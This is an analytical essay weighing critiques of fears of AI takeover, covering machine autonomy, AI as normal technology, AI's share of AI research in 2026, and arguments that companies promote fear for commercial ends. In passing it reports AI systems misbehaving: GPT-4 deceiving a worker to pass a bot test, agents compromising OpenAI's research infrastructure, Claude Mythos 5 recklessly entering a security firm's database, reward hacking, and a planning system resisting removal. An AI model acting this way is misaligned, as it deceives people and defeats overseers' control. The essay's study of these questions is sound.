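
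The confusion about autonomy is still common, and Johnson and Verdicchio are right to object to it. Their objection is a good reason to ignore films about resentful robots, but it does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, which requires a system that can plan but not one that has free will.

### Purposes, life and the wish to dominate

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues that only living things have purposes of their own, so people must tell a machine what to value, however intelligent it becomes. He says a machine would have to be alive to act against its makers, meaning that it could preserve itself and reproduce without human help. Rats and cockroaches do this with very little intelligence. He thinks anyone worried about a competing form of life should watch biotechnology laboratories instead.

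Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls general AI an illusion that distracts governments from regulating real uses of the technology. According to Georgia Tech, he blames the boat-racing program's behaviour on a fault in its reward scheme. People who fear takeover also blame the reward scheme, but they disagree with his view that when a machine does something wrong, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem".

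Engineers can easily reprogram a machine when the fault lies in a scoring rule and the damage is a lost boat race. Reprogramming is harder when they have trained a model's behaviour instead of writing it. They also cannot start until they notice the fault, which took Anthropic months in one case. Mueller's claim that machines have no purposes of their own does little to address this problem, because a guided missile has none either and still steers towards its target.

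His argument about physical limits is stronger. Georgia Tech reports his argument that a machine could not escape human control without robots to act for it and a power supply that it could maintain, which no data centre has. This is a strong objection to any sudden takeover in which machines get rid of people, since the machines would soon lose their electricity. It is a weaker objection to a takeover that leaves people alive and working. Dictators also depend on farmers and power workers, and they stay in control by making it dangerous to refuse.

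The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, which is different from wanting something. He thought that stories of conquering machines project the psychology of an aggressive male onto the idea of intelligence. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved both intelligence and a drive for power because they lived in groups where rank affected survival, and that engineers can build intelligence without that drive.

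Bostrom agrees with Pinker that an intelligent machine need not want power for its own sake. They disagree about whether such a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal. Russell raised this with LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, using his example of a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on after delivering the coffee, and that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

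The models in Anthropic's four cases from 2026 showed no sign of wanting anything beyond the exercise, and LeCun is probably right that machines will not want to dominate unless something in their training makes them. But a contractor's mistake put those models online, which makes it harder to share his confidence that people will be careful.

### Fear as projection

Other critics write mainly about the people who fear machines. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, a June 2023 article in the online magazine *Spiked*, Lewis argued that the fear "comes from our elites' diminished view of human agency". In his view, experts who see humans as passive victims of forces such as climate change and pandemics naturally imagine AI as another such force. He contrasted them with Vasily Grossman, who had lived through the Second World War and still imagined, in his novel *Life and Fate* (finished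 around 1960), a future machine that would write poems and feel pity for a sick puppy.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a sharper version of this argument in 2017. Musk had described an AI told to pick strawberries that covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine closely resembled a technology company, which also pursues growth without considering whether it should. He thought executives were afraid of software that would behave as they did. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, borrows from literary scholars the idea that fear of a monster is really fear of oneself. On this reading, people who worry about AI may be worried about their own incompetence with new tools, or about prejudices that a biased system has learned from them.

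Some of this is quite likely true. It explains why fears of AI take the shapes they do, and Chiang's comparison is useful even to someone who shares the fear, since companies are a familiar example of organisations that keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving anyone. But a fear can begin as projection and still be justified. Critics could also make the same kind of argument about people who aren't afraid, and say they are calm because they can't bear to think of humans losing their place.

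Lewis's evidence has not held up well. He described ChatGPT as a machine that "can only regurgitate language without understanding a single word". Language models have since settled open problems in mathematics, which they could not have done by only regurgitating language, whether or not they understand it. He also accused the experts of technological determinism, but the open letter he criticised called for a temporary halt to training the largest models. People who thought humans were powerless would have had no reason to sign it.

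### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, credit AI with much more ability than Lewis does. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species and the determinism they think goes with it.

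Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. The last step is slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Organisations change even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely adopted program for predicting sepsis in American hospitals, which turned out to miss about two-thirds of cases.

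They also argue that intelligence matters less than power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit a system's power without making it less intelligent. They can do this with methods already used in engineering and computer security, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic shutoffs. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They say a system that misread instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

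Carlsmith would reply that a system might behave well in the minor jobs precisely because it can predict its makers' reactions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, to be solved with better tests. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed Mythos 5's recklessness, but its action-blocking monitors caught such behaviour without anyone first having to fix the model's goals. This is much the approach Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

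They have made their position more precise since the essay appeared. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the "AI 2027" forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing. The essay's view makes fear of present systems look exaggerated, but by its authors' own account it would not apply to the systems that Christiano fears.

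### Who does the research

Johnson and Verdicchio's last complaint was that futurists jump to the end of a technology's development and skip the steps along the way. Those steps would include many decisions by designers about what to build and by users about what to hand over to machines. They concluded that "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation". Most historians of technology would agree. But Johnson and Verdicchio also expected human decisions to move further from the work itself as AI developed, and insisted only that people would take part at some point.

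AI research is a good place to check how far people have moved, because an intelligence explosion would have to happen there. Three leading companies published relevant figures in 2026. Anthropic's are in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026).

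| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | AI research and development, weighted by human working time, in which Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision |
| OpenAI | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March | Tasks of two to four human hours that researchers gave to agents and the agents finished unaided |
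| Google DeepMind | 88%, reported in October 2026 | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute |

The percentages measure different things, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic's estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's covers only work that researchers chose to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Results also varied greatly by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

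All three sets of figures support Johnson and Verdicchio's basic point that people remain involved. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report, states that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and only a minimal share of the agents' output was high-level planning. People also stepped in when they noticed a problem, as the critics would expect. In July, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions.

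However, people can be involved in work without controlling it. By October, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who did nothing but check them would have between ten and eleven minutes for each hour of agent activity. Much of that activity needs no checking, and running time is a poor measure of useful work. Still, a researcher in that position cannot follow most of what the agents do and has to rely on summaries, tests and other programs.

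Human researchers are also losing some of their lead in judgement. Research consists largely of deciding what to try next, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. OpenAI staff said humans had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas, while others still complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop".

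DeepMind's account supports the critics most, because the company reported no significant acceleration in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, weakened that account by calling AI's help in building newer AI models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026).

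METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work and about 15 interviews with staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explained about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

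This diagnosis has weakened more than Johnson and Verdicchio's other two. They argued that every path to superintelligence runs through human decisions. People still make the large decisions, such as what to fund and what to release, but AI has begun to make some of the many small ones that the argument also relied on. AI's share, as measured by Anthropic, rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. This does not make any outcome inevitable, since the companies could still assign the work differently. But leaving some human decisions out of a forecast is a smaller mistake now than it was in 2017.

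### Follow the humans

*AI Anxiety* concludes that anxiety about AI is justified but should be directed at people. Johnson and Verdicchio advise anyone worried about AI to "follow the humans" who invest in it, design it, put it into institutions and decide when it has been tested enough. These people may be tempted to be negligent because automation promises such large benefits, and they may serve some people's interests at the expense of others'.

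Edward Lee, an engineer with forty years' experience of writing software, doubts that anyone controls technology. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he argues that designers are like agents of mutation in an evolutionary process. They copy and adjust what exists, their tools shape most of the result, and users decide what survives. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Badly made boats sank and nobody copied them, so the sea in effect shaped their design. Lee concludes that people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it, though they can influence it slightly.

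Lee's description fits social media, with its billions of users, better than it fits the most advanced AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and their executives can halt a training run, as OpenAI's did. For now, then, there are identifiable people to watch, though it is harder to see what they do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

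### Hard to stop without a will of its own

People who fear takeover can accept nearly everything the critics say about machine minds and still reply that a system can be hard to stop without human-like autonomy. This has already happened with much simpler software. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far too often and brought thousands of machines to a halt. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that few people received them in time. The program had no desires, and it was not alive in Mueller's sense because it depended completely on other people's computers.

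Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a similar experience in 2012 with software on its own premises. An old piece of code began sending millions of unintended orders. The staff made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. By the time they stopped the trading, about 45 minutes later, the firm had lost more than $440 million. All the people Johnson and Verdicchio would want included in an account of the system were present and had full authority to switch it off.

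People recovered from both accidents because neither program could adapt when someone tried to remove it. A capable planning system might adapt to avoid removal if staying in operation helped it finish its task, and this would be a practical problem whether or not machines have goals in the same sense as people. Critics can reasonably answer that nobody has yet permanently lost control of such a system. That is an argument about how well people's defences work, and pointing out that machines have no free will does not help settle it.

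People who earn their living from a system, or who have forgotten how to manage without it, can also make it harder to stop. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that AI can go out of human control, and that even where people can turn the machines off, the consequences will be worse the more people depend on them. A hospital that has let AI run its wards for ten years, and has not replaced the staff who used to do the work, could still switch the system off, but its patients would suffer.

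## The case that fear is promoted for commercial ends

Some critics think people fear a machine takeover largely because AI companies have encouraged them to. On this view, a company gains when the public believes its products could end the world, so people should treat an AI executive's warning as a kind of advertisement. Most of these critics think AI already does a good deal of ordinary damage, and that talk of takeover helps the companies avoid answering for it.

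The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue at length in *The AI Con* (2025) that fear of AI is promoted for commercial ends. They begin with a meeting in Washington in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI ending in catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna regard these numbers as fantasy and call talk of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios".

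### Four ways a warning can pay

A company that says its product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily capable. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a story from the system card for GPT-4, a document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. In the story, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. OpenAI did not mention the prompts and help that people had given the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari was among those who retold the story. Quanta Magazine suggests that companies volunteer such accounts because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

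Danger is good advertising only when it comes from the same ability that makes the product useful. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies* (2026), imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. That would sell no trucks, because catching fire is no part of what makes a truck useful. But a model that can break into computer networks can also find the weak points in a customer's own network. Warnings about disobedience are much worse advertising. When Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had recklessly entered a security company's database, it gave customers a reason not to trust the model with their passwords.

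Critics also say that distant dangers draw attention away from present harms. Bender and Hanna give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020 after a face-recognition system wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a theft. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI, questioned in June 2023 how much attention worries about extinction deserved. It adds that critics mostly make such arguments in interviews and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly work develops them rigorously. The arguments assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to others, which experiments could test.

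Warnings may also lead to rules that benefit the companies giving them. A large company can pay for lawyers, testers and safety reports that a small rival cannot afford. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, argues that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives get to write and that hinder smaller or foreign competitors.

Companies can tell investors and customers that AI is coming whatever anyone decides, so they will lose out if they don't take part. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna says AI hype relies on fear of missing out. A manager worries about being overtaken by competitors, and a teacher about failing to prepare students for work. Bender adds that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem both call it imminent and inevitable. Bender's description fits some executives well, but not the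 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop superintelligence from being built and so must think this is possible.

These four claims do not fit together easily, because a danger has to seem close to hurry investors but distant to distract from present harms. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that industry leaders manage both by describing human-level AI as near enough to need money now, but too vague and distant for anyone to check the promise. The paper calls this "deep hype". The label fits the claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI will help people colonise the galaxy. It fits forecasts about mathematics and programming less well, because people can check those, and AI systems have now met many of them.

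### Promises, allies and criti-hype

Sociologists were studying how technologists use claims about the future to raise money long before the current AI companies existed, in a field known as the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but someone has to keep paying for it. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) quotes an early article by Harro van Lente and colleagues, which called expectations "performative", meaning that they can help to bring about what they describe, because they attract "the interest of necessary allies".

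Pierre-Benoît Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* explains how one technological option among several can come to look like a necessity. Someone identifies an urgent problem and offers a technology as the solution. If enough specialists find the offer credible, governments and investors fund it. They build laboratories, write standards and train people, while rival approaches go without funds and fall behind. The people who made the promise are also committed to it, because their backers expect results. This process resembles Hughes's technological momentum, except that it can begin before a working system exists.

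*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies these ideas to essays about human-level AI by people leading its development. Audiences trust such writers to say what is technically possible because they are close to the work. That trust helps them attract the money and talent that make their predictions more likely to come true.

Joly also noticed that promoters tend to tell investors that a technology is revolutionary but tell a worried public that it is nothing unusual. Promoters of genetic engineering, for example, told anxious people that farmers had always modified plants. AI executives have often done the opposite and told the public that their technology could be catastrophic. Either these warnings are something other than promotion, or fear has become a way of making promises. The sociology of expectations cannot settle which, because it studies the effects of promises rather than the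 sincerity of the people who make them.

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. A critic who believes Facebook's claims about how well it can influence people, and warns that this threatens free will, helps Facebook sell advertisements. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to fears about AI.

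*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how criti-hype could affect legislation. Some companies sell software that they say can read people's emotions from their faces or voices, often with little evidence that it works. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on the danger that such software might manipulate emotions on a mass scale, and so assumed that it worked very well. Campaigners got lawmakers to focus instead on the harm it was already doing. A rule against mass manipulation would not have helped someone who lost a job because the software misread their face.

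The researcher danah boyd, who wrote that investors like deterministic pitches, thinks critics have similar incentives. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, she notes that dark predictions make good opinion pieces and appeal to the foundations that pay critics. In a later talk, *A Sociology of Dragons*, she worried that many of her friends had adopted the technology industry's own belief in inevitability. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), makes the same complaint about Bernie Sanders. Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, an estimate his staff got by asking ChatGPT. Scherer argues that when politicians accept that AI is about to transform everything, they end up debating policy on the industry's terms.

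The concept of criti-hype is useful but easy to misuse. It applies only if the seller's claims are inflated, and someone has to show that separately. If a company says its software can break into networks and it can, a critic who repeats the claim is passing on a correct warning. Scherer tries to show that the claims are inflated, arguing that language models produce plausible text with no regard for truth and that AI has brought no measurable gain in productivity. The argument about truth is now as outdated as Lewis's remark about regurgitating language. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review by the blogger benthams, makes a similar criticism of Bender and Hanna, arguing that their account of what AI can do is accurate for 2020 but not for later systems.

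### Tobacco's strategy in reverse

In 2026 several writers renewed the charge that AI companies were promoting fear for commercial gain. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares these companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to keep asking for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Most industries have since copied them, and Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. AI executives, by contrast, talk up the future dangers of their own products.

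Kayser-Bril thinks the executives did this to escape regulation. When Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with proven problems such as discrimination. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a statement about the risk of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States.

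This timing is suggestive, and Musk is especially open to the charge because he set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he called for a pause. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the call for a pause, so they broke no promise by carrying on. The extinction statement came from a non-profit, and Hinton was among the many academics who signed it. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still covered discrimination in areas such as hiring, and it added duties for the makers of the most capable general models. If the companies wanted fear to protect them from the Act, it did not work very well. The EU did later postpone the rules for high-risk uses, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), but that was three years after the warnings, and European leaders were by then worried about falling behind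 in AI.

The tobacco comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger, so a company that announces it may be doing so because its leaders are worried.

Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and argues that the pitch has changed. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of existential risk. By April 2026 such talk had gone out of fashion, and he and other executives were warning that AI would destroy jobs. Job loss makes a better advertisement than extinction, because an employer who hears that software can replace staff has a reason to buy it. But talk of extinction returned within months. In September, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

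Newport wrote his article after Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their products could devastate the world, they should stop making them and do everything possible to stop other companies too, and that if they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

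A company could escape Newport's dilemma by arguing that others will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to be in the lead. Newport mocks companies that pose as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". He is right that this defence assumes the technology is inevitable, and any company can use it to excuse itself, as any robot builder could in Warwick's day. But the defence could be sincere, and it could be correct if rivals would carry on regardless. Newport makes a stronger case that the companies owe the public a justification than that they are lying.

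The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article in 2026 that compares AI companies' warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic named in the 1970s. The comparison is loose, because critics of IBM used the phrase to describe how its salespeople made customers nervous about buying a competitor's computers, whereas AI companies are warning about their own products. The article begins with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its abilities had grown so much. The announcement drew attention to the model, but independent evidence supported the warning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

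### Sacks against Clark

Most of the critics discussed so far want tighter control of technology companies, but in October 2025 someone who wanted less regulation made a very similar accusation. It was a response to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had just published. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was both optimistic and deeply afraid, partly because AI systems had begun to help design their successors.

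David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Regulatory capture usually means officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

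Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended Anthropic and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejected the accusation.

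Parts of the speech could support Sacks's case. Clark said that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also said that AI companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure the following year and that he saw no technical obstacles ahead. An investor could easily take that as a reason to buy shares. But the policies he proposed would be poorly suited to crushing startups. He urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. The Californian safety law that Anthropic had supported a month earlier placed its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

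Sacks also had a financial interest, since venture capitalists tend to gain when startups face fewer rules. If such an interest is a reason to discount Clark's warning, it is also a reason to discount Sacks's reassurance. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) presents Sacks's post as part of a frustration with the company that had been building for months.

Sacks also disagrees with the critics on the left about what fear does. He thinks it produces too much regulation, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says talk of danger helps keep regulators away. Both could be partly right, because a company might welcome a light rule to avoid a strict one. But anyone who accuses the companies of using fear should say in advance which laws they expect to result, because if new rules and the absence of rules both count as proof, no evidence could count against the accusation.

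### Warnings that cost something

Decades before any of today's AI companies existed, Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good warned that machines might take control. Clark and Amodei first wrote about the boat-racing program in December 2016, when OpenAI was a small non-profit with no product and more than four years before they helped found Anthropic. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, though they could still have spread it once it became useful to them.

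Many of the people giving warnings have no AI product to sell, and some have left jobs or risked money to speak out. Hinton profited from AI's commercial boom in 2012, when he and two students auctioned their company, which had no product, to Google for $44 million. He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of "AI 2027", the forecast of imminent superintelligence, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares by refusing. He had already left when Hanna told KQED that he worked at OpenAI, which she offered as evidence that people who predict doom belong to the industry.

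*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that studying an obscure and unintuitive subject for many years would be an odd way for non-profits and research institutes to seek money. This is a good argument about the early 2000s, when hardly anyone cared about the subject, but it has become weaker as the subject has attracted donors, publishers and large audiences. Scherer points out that the technology investor Peter Thiel helped finance the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Non-profits also depend on an interested audience.

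Fear now appears to hurt the companies. Axios reported in September 2026 that they were "in full panic" because the public disliked AI and opposed data centres. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, drew 142 million views on X with his warning, and members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for restrictions. Axios also notes that staff at AI companies see models weeks before the public does, so they may be reacting to progress that their critics cannot see. Fear could still have helped the companies in 2023, since a sales pitch can work for a time and then backfire.

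### Lying, believing and being chosen

Many critics who say that companies promote fear for money do not accuse executives of lying. Kayser-Bril thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret plan. In this account, executives noticed that talk of extinction worked and kept using it. Bender and Hanna write that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. Bode distinguishes executives who market fear from engineers who have genuinely frightened themselves, and boyd says builders' pleas for regulation seem sincere.

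The best evidence of deliberate deception would be private documents in which executives dismissed the dangers they described in public. The documents released so far suggest, if anything, that the executives were sincere. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He sounds sincere, but he was also seeking support from a rich man known to fear AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the email was a pitch.

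A warning that makes the speaker money deserves less weight than one that goes against the speaker's interests, even if both are sincere. People more readily believe things that benefit them, and someone who has spent years telling investors that AI will be immensely powerful has a reason not to reconsider.

Investors could also fill the industry with frightened people without anyone lying or fooling themselves. Suppose a hundred engineers look at the same evidence, and ten conclude that superintelligence is close and dangerous. An investor who wants the largest return funds those ten, because the other ninety are only offering a useful tool. A journalist who then interviews the heads of AI companies will find all ten sincerely afraid. Their agreement is very weak evidence of the danger, because the investor chose them for a belief that tends to go with the fear, and the ninety who disagree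 work elsewhere.

Real investors do not select so strictly, but boyd and Belsunces Gonçalves both say that venture capitalists reward founders who make very large claims. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to apply to the companies building it. Opinions from outside those companies are therefore especially valuable. The AI researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed were far less worried than Christiano, though their typical estimate was still high. Most had probably never sought venture capital, although people who think AI matters are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

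## How belief in inevitability shapes expectations of machine autonomy

People who believe that nobody can stop the development of AI can easily come to believe that AI will act for itself, but the first belief does not imply the second. In 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He was predicting that researchers would keep inventing and companies would keep building. The AI they produced could still do only what people told it to do.

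### From unstoppable technology to wilful machines

The inference from inevitability to machine autonomy usually begins when a speaker leaves out the people who fund, build and buy a technology, a habit that Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness. The technology then becomes the subject of the sentence, so "employers are replacing clerks with software" becomes "AI is replacing clerks". This shorthand is common and does little harm, as when people say that the car changed cities. The mistake is to take the verb literally and treat a forecast that employers will buy more software as a fact about what the software wants.

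Bernie Sanders, for example, opens his October 2025 video by saying that AI and robotics will have "a transformative impact" on the United States and the rest of the world. AI and robotics are the subject of the sentence, which mentions no companies, investors or lawmakers, although somebody has to build these systems, pay for them and decide where to use them.

In Technology and Society, Zachary writes that Sanders sees AI as "a species of alien", arising from technologies "that appear to have intentions of their own". Sanders does not say that AI has intentions, and nothing Zachary quotes from the video mentions them. Although he was criticising determinism, Zachary turned a forecast about AI's effects into a belief about its intentions.

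Zachary similarly claims that President Joe Biden, in his farewell address of January 2025, described AI as a new thing "requesting that we obey its dictates". Biden actually said that AI could create new threats to people's rights and privacy "unless safeguards are in place", and that the people must govern.

Zachary also wonders whether Sanders suffers from "false consciousness", Friedrich Engels's term for being unaware of the real motives for one's actions. Sanders was more likely using shorthand, because he soon returns to the people involved and says that AI should not just enrich "a small number of multi-billionaires". Zachary argues more convincingly that politicians who talk about AI as if it simply arrives tend to propose "guardrails" against its excesses and seldom ask what kind of AI people should build.

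### Forecasts and warnings

"Machines will take over if people build superintelligence without adequate safeguards" is a conditional warning. It becomes the unconditional forecast "machines will take over" only with the added assumption that people will build it that way.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that companies will build superintelligence without safeguards, and a 90 per cent chance that machines will take over if they do. That person should put the chance of takeover by this route at 45 per cent. A hard determinist would replace the 50 per cent with 100 per cent and add that no human decision could lower it. A forecast of takeover depends on hard determinism only if it means that takeover will happen whatever people do. Someone who forecasts takeover because they expect governments to fail is making a pessimistic judgement about politics. A warning about takeover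 does not depend on determinism, but it does assume that a machine could act against people and win.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute founded by Timnit Gebru that concentrates on AI's present harms. It examines each text's vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives science, and how much it leaves to human choice. The texts differ on nearly everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are determinist because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's account "explicitly fatalistic".

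A warning that disaster will come unless people act is not determinist, because it assumes that action could prevent the disaster. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. Similarly, the institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and DAIR holds that people can refuse to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive when they complain that each text offers only one way out, though that is a false dilemma rather than determinism. A politician who believes that the choice is between a global off-switch and extinction has little reason to consider partial measures.

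Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, comes much closer to determinism, and he is not afraid of machines at all. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows the philosopher Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for a cycle in which inventions lower prices, people spend what they save on new things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet the demand. He says this process "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Fortune (2023) pointed out that he does not mention hundreds of years of market crashes. Andreessen also expects an "intelligence takeoff", but insists that "All the machines work for us."

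Andreessen believes that technology will keep advancing and that machines will remain under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that superintelligent machines would act against people and that governments could prevent anyone from building them. Both positions are coherent, so neither inevitable technological progress nor machine autonomy implies the other.

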